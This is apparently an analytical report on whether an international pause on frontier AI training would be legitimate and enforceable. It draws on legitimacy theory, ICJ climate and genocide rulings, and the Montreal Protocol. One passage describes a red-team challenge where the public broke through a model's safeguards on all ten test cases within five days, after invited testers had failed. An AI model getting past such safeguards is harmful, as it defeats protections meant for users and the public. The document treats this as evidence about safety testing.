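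Raz's account partly suits a pause, because every government has a reason to avoid a catastrophe and none can be sure of doing so alone. But unlike a driver, who gains nothing by switching sides while everyone else keeps left, a state that went on training AI while the others stopped might gain a great deal. A pause therefore needs inspectors and penalties as well as an agreed rule.

Hershovitz objects that Raz's test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. A wise dictator could pass the test by issuing better rules than people would have chosen, and an elected parliament could fail it by passing foolish ones. Yet most of us think having a say matters even when it does not improve the decision. American and Chinese experts might well choose a better training threshold than an assembly of 190 states would, but Brazil could still reasonably complain that it had no say.

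### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane combine parts of these accounts. Their standard asks for:

- the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights;
- minimal moral acceptability, which means that the institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence;
- comparative benefit, or results that states could not get without the institution and that no feasible alternative would greatly improve on;
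- institutional integrity, which an institution lacks if its conduct departs grossly from its own procedures and declared goals;
- enough openness for outsiders to challenge its decisions, its goals and the rules for holding it to account.

Openness matters partly because outsiders often cannot check directly whether the other conditions are met. But they can see whether officials are withholding the evidence, and if officials are, outsiders have good reason to doubt that those conditions are met.

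The NPT does best on comparative benefit. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb also helped keep the number down, but few governments would prefer a world without the NPT. The treaty does worst on integrity, because disarmament is one of its declared goals, yet the five states that most need to disarm plan to keep their weapons for decades. Its openness is also uneven, since non-nuclear parties must accept inspection of all their nuclear material while the nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer.

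The standard's main weakness is that it leaves a lot to judgement. Acceptability, benefit and integrity each strengthen an institution's claim to legitimacy, but none is strictly required, and Buchanan and Keohane don't say how to weigh them against each other. They accept that a body without integrity could still be legitimate if it protected basic human rights and the alternatives were worse. That reasoning is sensible for an ordinary institution, but anyone who believes the alternative to a pause is human extinction could use it to excuse almost anything the body in charge of the pause did.

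### What a pause led by two powers would need

The MIRI draft's prohibitions are fairer than the NPT's, but its decision-making is less fair. Its training limits would bind the United States and China as tightly as Brazil, whereas the NPT exempts five states from its central ban. But the draft's two-member Executive Council could change the rules for every party. An NPT amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and the members of the IAEA's board, and then binds only the states that ratify it.

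The two superpowers have a practical reason to offer other states better terms. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause without global enforcement would fail once the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. The superpowers therefore need other states to cooperate, which gives those states bargaining power.

Countries other than the superpowers would be wise to bargain for something more definite than Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI has suggested offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters, but unless the treaty guaranteed this access, the superpowers could withdraw it at any time. The treaty could specify a minimum share of computing time, regulated prices for approved models, and funds for uses such as health and farming. It would also need a body to hear governments' complaints when a supplier refused to deliver.

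The IAEA's board is a workable model for giving states a say in decisions. It has 35 members, some chosen for their advanced nuclear technology and the rest elected to represent the regions of the world. A similar board for AI would include the United States and China alongside elected states with no frontier laboratory. A board of that size is slower than two governments, and speed matters when methods change in months. One possible solution builds on the MIRI draft, under which an urgent change lapses after thirty days unless it is confirmed. The full board could decide whether to confirm it.

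Public opinion looks favourable in Britain and the United States, the two countries with the best-known polls. In a YouGov survey that *Time* reported in February 2025, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. In an American survey published by the Future of Life Institute that October, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until developers had proved it safe, or should never be developed. Groups that campaign for limits on AI commissioned both polls. Respondents did not have to consider what a pause might involve, such as a register of chips, slower medical research or a council run by the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) likewise considers public support plausible in both countries but notes that data from most other countries are sparse.

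Polls also measure only whether people regard something as legitimate, not whether it is. Ratification would be stronger evidence of democratic authorisation. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, and opponents would raise the drawbacks during the debate.

Finally, other states would need access to the evidence behind the rules. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body passes whatever it learns to the American and Chinese governments. Buchanan and Keohane see a similar problem at the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A scientific panel drawn from many countries could publish regular assessments, explain each change to the thresholds, and let outside researchers respond before it took effect. The panel would have to keep some findings secret, such as instructions for training a dangerous model. Buchanan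 and Keohane allow for such exceptions but put the burden of proof on whoever wants the secrecy.

### How a pause would end

A pause with no defined end looks more like a permanent settlement that favors the states already ahead than like a precaution. Finke reviewed nine arms control and environmental treaties and found none with a provision for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most instead have rules for a party that wants to leave early.

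Finke imagines that NATO members and China have agreed to limit training compute and to raise the limit in steps once a condition is met. He grades possible conditions by whether they would track the real risk, whether everyone could tell they had been met, and how much control they leave to each state. The table gives his grades for five conditions.

| Condition for raising the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty |
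|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limit stays unless all parties agree to end it | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date passes | Low | High | Medium |
| Existing AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations advance far enough | High | Medium | Medium |

A rating of "medium" seems generous for the absence of incidents. As Finke himself points out, good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence that much more capable models will behave well. Anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an incident deliberately.

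Progress in safety is the condition that best matches the reason for pausing, but it is also the hardest to define. States might ask a council of experts whether the danger has passed, but governments could disagree with the council about which dangers matter, and might refuse to join the treaty if its answer were binding. A more concrete test could require a capable AI model that never produces harmful output under attack. Finke describes an experiment in which invited testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to break through a model's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that had relied on the first result would have raised the limit too early.

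Governments could also join for different reasons, which would make it harder for them to agree to end the pause. Scher and colleagues welcome this range of motives, noting that a halt would also help with unemployment, misuse and military instability, so people who do not fear a loss of control might support it. That makes a broad coalition easier to assemble, but a government that joined to protect jobs would not be satisfied by a breakthrough in controlling AI.

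Finke recommends imposing the limit at once and working out the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on its proposals by then, they could agree to extend the pause for two years or let it end. Individual states could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

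The articles of the MIRI draft contain no such procedure, although Scher and colleagues suggest conditions outside the articles. Finke cites three of these: an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution. His own plan specifies who would propose the conditions and by when, but it seems to favour whoever wants to resume development. If an extension needs everyone's agreement, one impatient government could block the conditions and the extension, then wait for the pause to lapse. AI companies that expected this would spend the fifth year preparing to restart. The MIRI draft has the opposite problem, because either superpower could keep the ban in place forever.

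One possible compromise, adapted from the original NPT rule, would let a majority extend the pause for another fixed period, but never indefinitely. States without frontier laboratories would then keep the bargaining power that the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995. The superpowers might not accept being outvoted, so the majority would probably have to include at least one of them.

### Disputed risk, surveillance and forgone benefits

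Experts disagree about how much danger a pause would avert, which matters for its legitimacy. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei at between 10 and 25%.

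Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. The comparison has some force, but engineers can estimate reactor failures from tests and operating records, while the figures for AI are personal judgements about systems that nobody has built.

A theory of legitimacy also cannot settle the factual question of whether a pause would prevent any harm. Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for people who disagree about justice, but a pause that prevented nothing would fail both their test of comparative benefit and Raz's test. This uncertainty affects how long a pause one can justify. A five-year pause with a compulsory review requires much weaker evidence than a ban that lasts until two governments decide to end it.

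A government could also use the monitoring required by a pause against its own people. A register of chips shows the state who owns powerful computers, and interviews with researchers reveal what they are working on and whom they talk to. The Chinese government, for example, would clearly have uses for that information. Scher and colleagues answer that advanced AI could itself provide mass surveillance and automated propaganda, but their answer would not help a scientist whose government used the inspections against her.

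The NPT is only partly reassuring here. IAEA inspectors mainly account for nuclear material, and Article IV protects peaceful research, whereas the MIRI draft would restrict research and monitor the people who do it. A pause that controlled only chips would be much easier to reconcile with human rights, but it would lose effectiveness sooner as training methods improved. If states decide they need the research restrictions, they could at least bar the use of inspection data for anything other than verification and let researchers appeal to an independent body. Persistent abuse would still make the arrangement illegitimate by Buchanan and Keohane's standard, unless the alternative were as bad as MIRI believes.

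A long pause would also deprive poorer countries of some benefits of AI. A better medical or teaching model might matter more in Malawi than in rich countries, which already have good hospitals and enough teachers. Malawi would be giving up those future benefits to help contain a risk it did not create.

Part of the answer is that people could keep using existing models, and that the MIRI draft allows for specialised systems such as those used to discover drugs. In many poor countries, a lack of electricity, internet access and trained staff probably limits the use of AI more than the quality of the best model does. Funding these would bring benefits during a pause. But this answer weakens the longer a pause lasts. A country might lose little in two years, but over twenty it might lose treatments that nobody can now describe.

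Poorer states would also suffer in a catastrophe, however, so fairness to them is not a decisive reason to reject a pause. A few companies, mostly in two countries, now choose how much risk everyone else bears, and the MIRI draft would let two governments choose how much benefit everyone else gives up. Malawi's government could reasonably object to both arrangements. A vote on whether to renew the pause would give it some say over both the risk and the delay.

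## The climate advisory opinions: can a state that never signed still be bound?

A pause treaty creates no duties for a non-party, yet a single non-party could defeat its purpose. Suppose the United States, China and 150 other states stopped training AI models above the treaty's limit and France stayed out. French law would still permit the banned training runs, and a laboratory could move its staff to Paris and rent the chips already there. The parties could refuse to sell France new hardware, but they could not accuse it of breaching the treaty.

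A state that never signed the treaty might still have a relevant duty under customary international law. A practice becomes custom when states generally follow it in the belief that the law requires it. The rule then binds every state except those that persistently objected while it was forming. One such rule, the no-harm rule, requires a state to take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states. Two international courts have recently explained what care states must take over climate change. Climate change resembles AI risk in that private companies cause much of it and every country is exposed.

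### From a smelter to the climate

The rule goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The United States and Canada agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. It held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter. The smelter stayed open, but the tribunal limited its emissions.

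In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice considered possible future harm. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina. The court said a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment, and must assess the likely effects of a risky project in advance. It found that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult Argentina as their river treaty required. But Argentina had not proved that the one mill in operation was causing unlawful pollution, and the court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle it.

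In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied similar reasoning to greenhouse gases at the request of a group of small island states. It advised that these gases count as marine pollution, so parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must take stringent care to limit them. However, the tribunal was interpreting the convention, which the United States has never joined.

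The International Court of Justice gave a broader answer in July 2025. The opinion was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's history, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) records that the judges held that the customary no-harm rule also protects the climate, even though no single country's emissions cause the damage and it is hard to assign each country its share. They rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct damage across a border, such as fumes from a smelter.

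### What the court said about due diligence

Due diligence is a duty to make a proper effort, and a state that takes every reasonable precaution has complied even if harm follows. A state can be in breach before anyone suffers damage, for instance by failing to assess a dangerous project. How much effort is reasonable depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and on what the state is able to do.

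To regulate private companies, the state needs laws, monitoring and effective enforcement. The court held that a government is responsible for its own failure to regulate, rather than for a company's emissions as if they were the state's own acts. An accuser therefore does not have to show that officials directed the company.

The judges said the law requires more of every state when scientists generally agree that significant harm is highly probable. When scientists do not yet agree, states still may not use the uncertainty as a reason to delay, and a state that ignores "plausible indications of potential risks" breaches its duty. States must also look for the information they need to judge the danger, and must sometimes notify and consult the countries it threatens.

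The court's passage on states outside the climate treaties matters most for France in the example. The court said that customary duties are the same for all states, whether or not they have joined a treaty. A non-party that cooperates with the parties in an equivalent way may be able to show compliance by pointing to the treaty standards it follows. If it does not cooperate, it bears "the full burden" of demonstrating that its policies meet its customary duties. The United States is in roughly this position, since the Trump administration has withdrawn it from the Paris Agreement, according to 24 Chasa's *Общото събрание на ООН подкрепи становище на Международния съд*.

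States also have a duty to cooperate. They need not conclude a treaty, but they must try in good faith to arrive at some suitable form of collective action. The court described the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate as an obligation owed to all, so even a state that has suffered no damage may demand that a violator stop.

### Does the rule reach AI?

The 2025 opinion concerns harm to the environment, but an AI catastrophe might begin with an attack on hospitals or banks. A lawyer would therefore probably start from an older and broader rule, that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The court applied this rule in the *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and more than 40 sailors died. It held that Albania must have known about the mines and, under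 this rule, should have warned the ships.

If AI agents running in a French data centre broke into a German hospital network, and France knew that they were likely to, this rule would fit quite well. But governments disagree about how far it extends to computers. France has said that states have a due diligence duty in cyberspace, whereas Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule to that effect. The rule is also harder to apply to training a model than to an attack, because training harms nobody by itself. A state that objected to it would have to argue that it creates an unacceptable risk of later harm.

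That argument is harder to make about superintelligence because experts disagree about the risk. Nobody could call it "indisputably established", as the climate judges called the risk to the climate. Those judges could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports governments had accepted for decades.

The law of the sea tribunal's test, which the International Court of Justice adopted, combines the probability of harm with its severity. A 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which would seem to justify very strict precautions. But a court would probably want evidence of the danger itself before multiplying probability by severity, because the same calculation would give legal force to almost any claim of possible extinction, however weak the evidence.

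The attack on Hugging Face and the laboratory leaders' warnings seem to count as "plausible indications of potential risks", so a government with a frontier laboratory on its territory could no longer claim it had no reason to investigate. There is much weaker evidence on what the government must then do.

A scientific body could strengthen the argument that a state that never signed is still bound. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to set up a 40-member panel on the effects and risks of AI, as Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reported. China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. A court could use firm conclusions from the panel about loss of control much as courts used the climate reports, but if the panel stayed divided, a government that wanted to carry on developing AI could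 cite the members who agreed with it.

### Safeguards or a halt

Due diligence normally requires safeguards rather than a halt to the activity. The Trail smelter kept running, Uruguay kept its mill, and the climate opinion did not ban fossil fuels. The court did say, however, that granting exploration licences or subsidies could form part of a breach. By analogy, France would have to license large training runs, require independent tests, monitor the developer and warn its neighbours of serious dangers, but it could let the training continue.

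A duty to halt would follow only if no safeguard could reduce the risk to a tolerable level. MIRI believes this is true of superintelligence. On that view, "all the means at its disposal" includes refusing permission, because nobody could repair the damage afterwards. The developer would reply that testing and containment are improving and that its next model is only slightly more capable than the last. To order a halt, a court would have to decide whether MIRI or the developer was right about the technology. A court could more easily decide whether the government had required a credible assessment before letting the training run begin, and find a breach if it had not. Such a ruling could stop a particular run for months, but it would not amount to an international pause.

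The International Court of Justice once ordered something like a pause. Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, and in 1973 the court issued provisional measures, an interim order that France avoid tests depositing fallout on their territory while the case was pending. France refused to take part in the proceedings and tested again within weeks. In 1974 it announced that its atmospheric tests would end. The court held that this public promise bound France and closed the case without deciding whether the tests had been lawful.

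The promise is perhaps the more useful part of that precedent. A government that stayed outside a pause treaty could still bind itself by publicly promising not to train above the threshold, provided it clearly meant to take on a legal obligation. A company's promise would not have that effect, and a politician's remark about guardrails would be too vague.

### Could the treaty itself become custom?

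The no-harm rule contains no figure such as 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty limit like that could bind France without its consent only if it became customary law. In 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands made a similar argument against West Germany, which had signed a convention on the continental shelf but never ratified it. They argued that the convention's method of dividing the seabed had become custom. The International Court of Justice accepted that this can happen, even within a few years, but only if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform, includes the states whose interests are specially affected, and shows that states consider the rule legally binding. The Court ruled for West Germany because Denmark and the Netherlands had not shown this.

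A pause treaty that included the United States and China would cover the most affected states, which would help establish a customary rule. But a party that stops training is presumably keeping its treaty promise, so its conduct is weak evidence of what it thinks the law would require without the treaty. Richard Baxter, an American scholar who later became a judge of the court, pointed out that wide membership can make custom harder to prove, because few states are left outside the treaty whose behaviour could supply the evidence. A limit that the technical body keeps revising would be especially unlikely to become custom. General duties to license and monitor large training runs have a better chance, since states might adopt them for their own reasons.

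Even if the treaty did not become custom, it could help to show what due diligence requires. The judges said in the 2025 opinion that treaties, and even non-binding standards, can do this. If 150 states had agreed that training above a certain level was too dangerous to allow, France would find it harder to argue that a responsible government could permit it without special precautions. This seems to be the most promising way for a treaty to affect a state that never joined it. It is still uncertain, because the judges were discussing climate treaties with nearly universal membership and three decades of practice, and a new pause treaty would have neither.

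France could also try to become a persistent objector. In 1951 the court considered a supposed ten-mile limit on the closing lines states could draw across bays, and said that it would in any case not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, has since said that a state must object clearly before the rule becomes law, let other states know, and keep objecting.

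Britain, France and the United States took this approach in 2017, when most other countries adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons. They said they would never join and would reject any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. A government that disliked a pause treaty could make the same statement on the day it opened for signature. That would probably protect the government from a new customary ban on training, but not from the no-harm rule, which has been law for decades and which France has accepted. Objecting also does not exempt a state from a peremptory norm, though nobody could seriously claim that a limit on AI training is one yet.

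### Who could sue

If France breached the no-harm rule, a country might be able to complain without having suffered damage, because the court has moved away from requiring it. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture on a huge scale, lived in Senegal for years without facing trial. Belgium sued Senegal, and in 2012 the court held that every party to the UN Convention against Torture has an interest in the others' compliance. Belgium therefore did not need any special injury to demand that Senegal prosecute or extradite Habré. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016.

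The Gambia took this further in November 2019, when it sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the persecution of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, although it had no direct connection to the persecution. The court ruled in 2022 that The Gambia did not have to be affected to bring the case, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the judges found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) notes that the court had never before held a state responsible for that crime.

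The judgment also clarified what an uninjured state can obtain. The Gambia could not claim money for itself, but Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) explains that it could seek guarantees against repetition and reparation for the victims. The court ordered Myanmar to investigate and punish those responsible, make restitution, and pay compensation where restitution is not enough. By the same logic, Malawi could ask a court to order a violator of a pause treaty to stop training, even if Malawi had no AI industry and had suffered no harm. It is much less settled whether Malawi could also take countermeasures.

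In the genocide case, Myanmar controlled much of the evidence and did not cooperate, so the judges were more willing to infer facts that only Myanmar could know. They still did not make Myanmar prove its innocence, and they required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide. The court would probably accept less conclusive evidence in a dispute over an unlicensed training run, and it could draw similar inferences if a government kept inspectors out of a data centre.

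All of this depends on consent to the court's jurisdiction. Myanmar had consented by accepting the clause of the Genocide Convention that sends disputes to the court. The United States and China are parties to the same convention but opted out of that clause when they joined. A pause treaty could include such a clause and forbid states to opt out, but the superpowers might then refuse to sign.

A clause of that kind would not help against a state that is not a party to the treaty. A claim against France under customary law would require a general declaration by France accepting the court's jurisdiction, and France withdrew its declaration in 1974, during the dispute over its nuclear tests. Britain, Canada and Japan have declarations with exceptions, so a claim against one of them might get further. A state can therefore owe an obligation to all other states even when no court has the power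 to rule on whether it has breached it.

The Gambia also waited seven years for its judgment, longer than the five-year pause in Plan A. A week after the ruling, Myanmar's president, Min Aung Hlaing, said his government would not comply with requirements it considered inappropriate (The Straits Times, *Myanmar will not comply with 'inappropriate' parts of genocide ruling*). The court cannot enforce its judgments. A winning state can turn to the Security Council, but China and Russia, both close to Myanmar's government, could veto any action there (ETV Bharat, *میانمار نے روہنگیا مسلمانوں کی نسل کشی سے متعلق عالمی عدالت*, 2026).

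### Asking the court about AI

States can get the International Court of Justice's view without suing anyone. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly may ask the court for an advisory opinion on any legal question. No country can veto the request, and the court can answer even if no country has accepted its jurisdiction. UN agencies can also ask, with the Assembly's authorisation, but only about their own work. For that reason, the court refused in 1996 to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons was lawful. It might likewise refuse a question about superintelligence from an agency concerned with telecommunications or education.

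The climate opinion shows how a small state can obtain an advisory opinion. Law students in the Pacific began the campaign in 2019, and Vanuatu took it up two years later. *General Assembly votes to seek World Court's opinion* (UN News, 2023) describes how Vanuatu and a core group of 17 countries got the Assembly to agree to the request in March 2023, without a vote. The court gave its opinion 28 months later.

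No state appears to have proposed an equivalent request on AI, though Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology. Koh also belongs to a group of experts that has published statements on how international law applies to cyber operations and, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, plans to address AI. Such statements could help a government draft a question, but only the Assembly or another authorised body can put one to the court.

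A majority for requesting an opinion from the court looks attainable. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the United States led the drafting. But the United States opposed the scientific panel in 2026, arguing that the UN should not dictate AI governance, and it would presumably oppose a request to the court even more strongly. The vote on the panel suggests that few states would join it, although some governments that welcome a study might hesitate to ask judges about their own duties.

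The wording of the question would matter a great deal. If the Assembly asked whether states must halt the development of superintelligence, it would be asking the judges to settle a scientific dispute, and they might well decline. It would do better to ask what duties states have to prevent significant harm to other states from advanced AI developed within their jurisdiction, and what follows if they neglect those duties. The court could then say, without estimating the probability of extinction, whether the no-harm rule extends beyond the environment, how much evidence of danger triggers it, and whether states owe the duty to all other states.

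The answer might disappoint supporters of a pause. When the Assembly asked about nuclear weapons, the judges found in 1996 that using them would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether a state could lawfully do so in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this finding, and the president's casting vote carried it. Nuclear-armed states have relied on that undecided question ever since. If the court advised that due diligence requires safeguards but no halt, AI laboratories and their governments would cite the opinion for years to oppose a pause.

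Even a favourable opinion would not be binding. The duties it described would bind states, because they come from custom and treaties, but no government would have to accept the court's account of them. The judges would also be unlikely to name a violator or set a training threshold. Sourgens emphasises that the climate opinion did not find that any particular state had broken the law.

In May 2026 the Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, for a resolution that welcomed the climate opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" (quoted in IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change*). The opponents included the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia, according to allAfrica (2026), so some of the countries whose oil and gas production matters most rejected even a political endorsement. Tabak (2026), in *What Impact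 for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case*, judged that concrete policy advances had been limited.

Advisory opinions can gain influence over time. In 2019 the court advised Britain to give up the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, as rapidly as possible. Britain replied that the opinion was not binding. Two years later a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal relied on the opinion in a dispute between Mauritius and the Maldives, treating Mauritius's sovereignty over the islands as settled. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius.

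## The Montreal Protocol: trade restrictions against states outside a treaty

Under customary law, the parties to a pause treaty have only an uncertain claim against a state that stays outside it, and often no court to hear that claim. They could still refuse to trade with that state. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty to have used this threat, and every member of the UN has joined it.

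The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam and for cleaning electronics. CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape, so a factory that moved to a country outside the treaty could have cancelled out the members' cuts. AI poses a similar problem, because moving a dangerous training run abroad does not make the finished model safer.

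### The rules for outsiders

The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* gives the text of the restrictions, and the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how the parties applied them in the protocol's first decade. The table pairs the restrictions with their closest equivalents for AI.

| Trade with non-parties | What the parties did | Equivalent for AI |
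|---|---|---|
| The chemicals themselves | Banned imports of the main CFCs from 1990 and exports from 1993 | AI chips |
| Products containing them | Listed refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and other goods for an import ban | Servers with AI chips inside |
| Products made with them | Dropped the idea in 1993 because detection cost too much | Drugs or software designed with a prohibited model |
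| Technology for making or using them | Promised to discourage exports | Chipmaking machines |

A pause treaty would have to restrict technology exports more tightly than the Montreal Protocol did, since a country with its own chip factories would no longer need to import chips. It probably could not restrict trade in goods designed with prohibited models, because nobody can tell from a finished drug, for example, which software helped to discover it.

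A country could avoid the restrictions without joining. Under paragraph 8, parties may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to show this. Conversely, paragraph 9 treats a party that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical.

The treaty also helped poorer countries comply. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay their "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of doing without CFCs. The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Developing and developed countries each have seven seats on its executive committee, and decisions need a two-thirds majority of both groups.

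The original treaty required a 50% cut in five CFCs by 1998. Within five years the parties had replaced this with a complete phase-out in developed countries by the end of 1995. They could move quickly because Article 2(9) lets them tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already controls without new ratifications. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of the parties voting can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new schedule binds every party after six months, including those that voted against it. As of 1997, according to the OECD, the parties had always reached consensus.

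This procedure would suit a training threshold that has to fall as methods improve. The MIRI draft also allows quick changes, but only the United States and China can block them. Under the Montreal formula, developing countries could block a change too.

### Why countries joined

South Korea's decision to join the treaty in 1992 is the best evidence that the trade restrictions worked. Its own factories met 36% of its demand for the chemicals in 1989 and 52% a year later, and the OECD thought it could probably have become self-sufficient. But Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened to close its main markets to goods made with CFCs. In 1993 the parties' experts advised that a ban on such goods was impracticable, so Korea seems to have joined partly because of a threat that was impracticable to carry out.

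India and China refused to join without funding. The treaty had included trade restrictions since 1987, but very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined until the parties agreed on the fund in 1990. That timing suggests that the restrictions alone were not enough. After India and China joined, the remaining countries had few non-members left to trade with, and each new member increased the pressure on them. The OECD concluded that it was impossible to separate the effects of the fund from those of the trade restrictions.

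The economist Scott Barrett (2008) gives the restrictions more credit. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* argues that the threat of restrictions was enough and that the parties never had to carry it out. Other countries believed the threat because a trade ban would have benefited the parties by stopping production from moving abroad at their expense.

Statistical studies differ on whether the trade restrictions led states to join. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, found little evidence that the behaviour of a country's largest trading partners influenced whether it ratified. Such an influence would be expected if fear of losing trade had been decisive. Ulrich Wagner later modelled ratification as a game in which each government's choice affects the others', and Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, cites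 his work for the view that the trade measures promoted full participation. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* compares 647 environmental treaties and finds that those with more trade restrictions tend to gain more members after they enter into force. This correlation does not show that the restrictions attract members, because negotiators may choose them for treaties that states already have strong reasons to join.

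The treaty seems to have helped create the cheap substitutes that people later gave as the reason for its success. They argue that industry already had these substitutes, so joining cost little. Dugoua tested this by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 leading substitutes, and found few before 1987. Patents on the substitutes then rose by about 400% compared with similar industrial chemicals that had no connection to ozone, or by 135% under a more conservative method. If companies had been hiding a breakthrough, patents would probably have surged as soon as governments signed. Instead the number climbed gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to test their toxicity and adapt equipment to them.

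Universal membership had several causes. The threat of trade restrictions probably mattered most to exporters like Korea, and the money probably mattered most to India and China. Falling costs made it easier for every country to stay.

### Russia's missed deadline and the return of CFC-11

In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the deadline at the end of the year. The treaty's drafters had made its procedure for such cases unlike a trial, because they expected that a government facing judges would become defensive and that many breaches would come from a lack of money or technical skill. A committee of ten parties gathers the facts and recommends a response. A meeting of all the parties then decides whether to offer help, issue a caution or, arguably, suspend some of the state's rights. A government can also report itself, as Russia in effect did.

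The parties supported financial aid for Russia on condition that it reported its progress, and they restricted its exports despite its objections. According to the OECD, from July 1996 Russia exported ozone-depleting chemicals only to developing-country parties and former Soviet states. Foreign donors paid to close Russia's CFC factories, which stopped production in December 2000, five years late.

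Meanwhile, smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes of the chemicals a year, some of it newly made but falsely labelled as recycled. In 1997 the parties adopted a licensing system for imports and exports. They also adopted the rule in UNEP's *Article 4A*, which bars a party that is still producing a chemical after its deadline from exporting used or recycled stocks of it. They rejected a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up licensing.

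A pause treaty could treat some breaches the same way. A government that could not find all its small chip clusters within the MIRI draft's 120 days would need technicians and money more than punishment. But the ozone layer could survive five more years of Russian production, whereas a five-year delay in stopping a frontier laboratory might defeat the purpose of a pause. Offers of help would also do little to persuade a government that was cheating deliberately.

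The parties faced apparent cheating in 2018. All of them were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, by 2010. But Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, and suspected unreported new production.

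In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Campaigners had already found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the chemical.

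China stepped up inspections and prosecutions, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000. Emissions from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level. The other parties achieved this without formally declaring China in breach or cutting off its trade.

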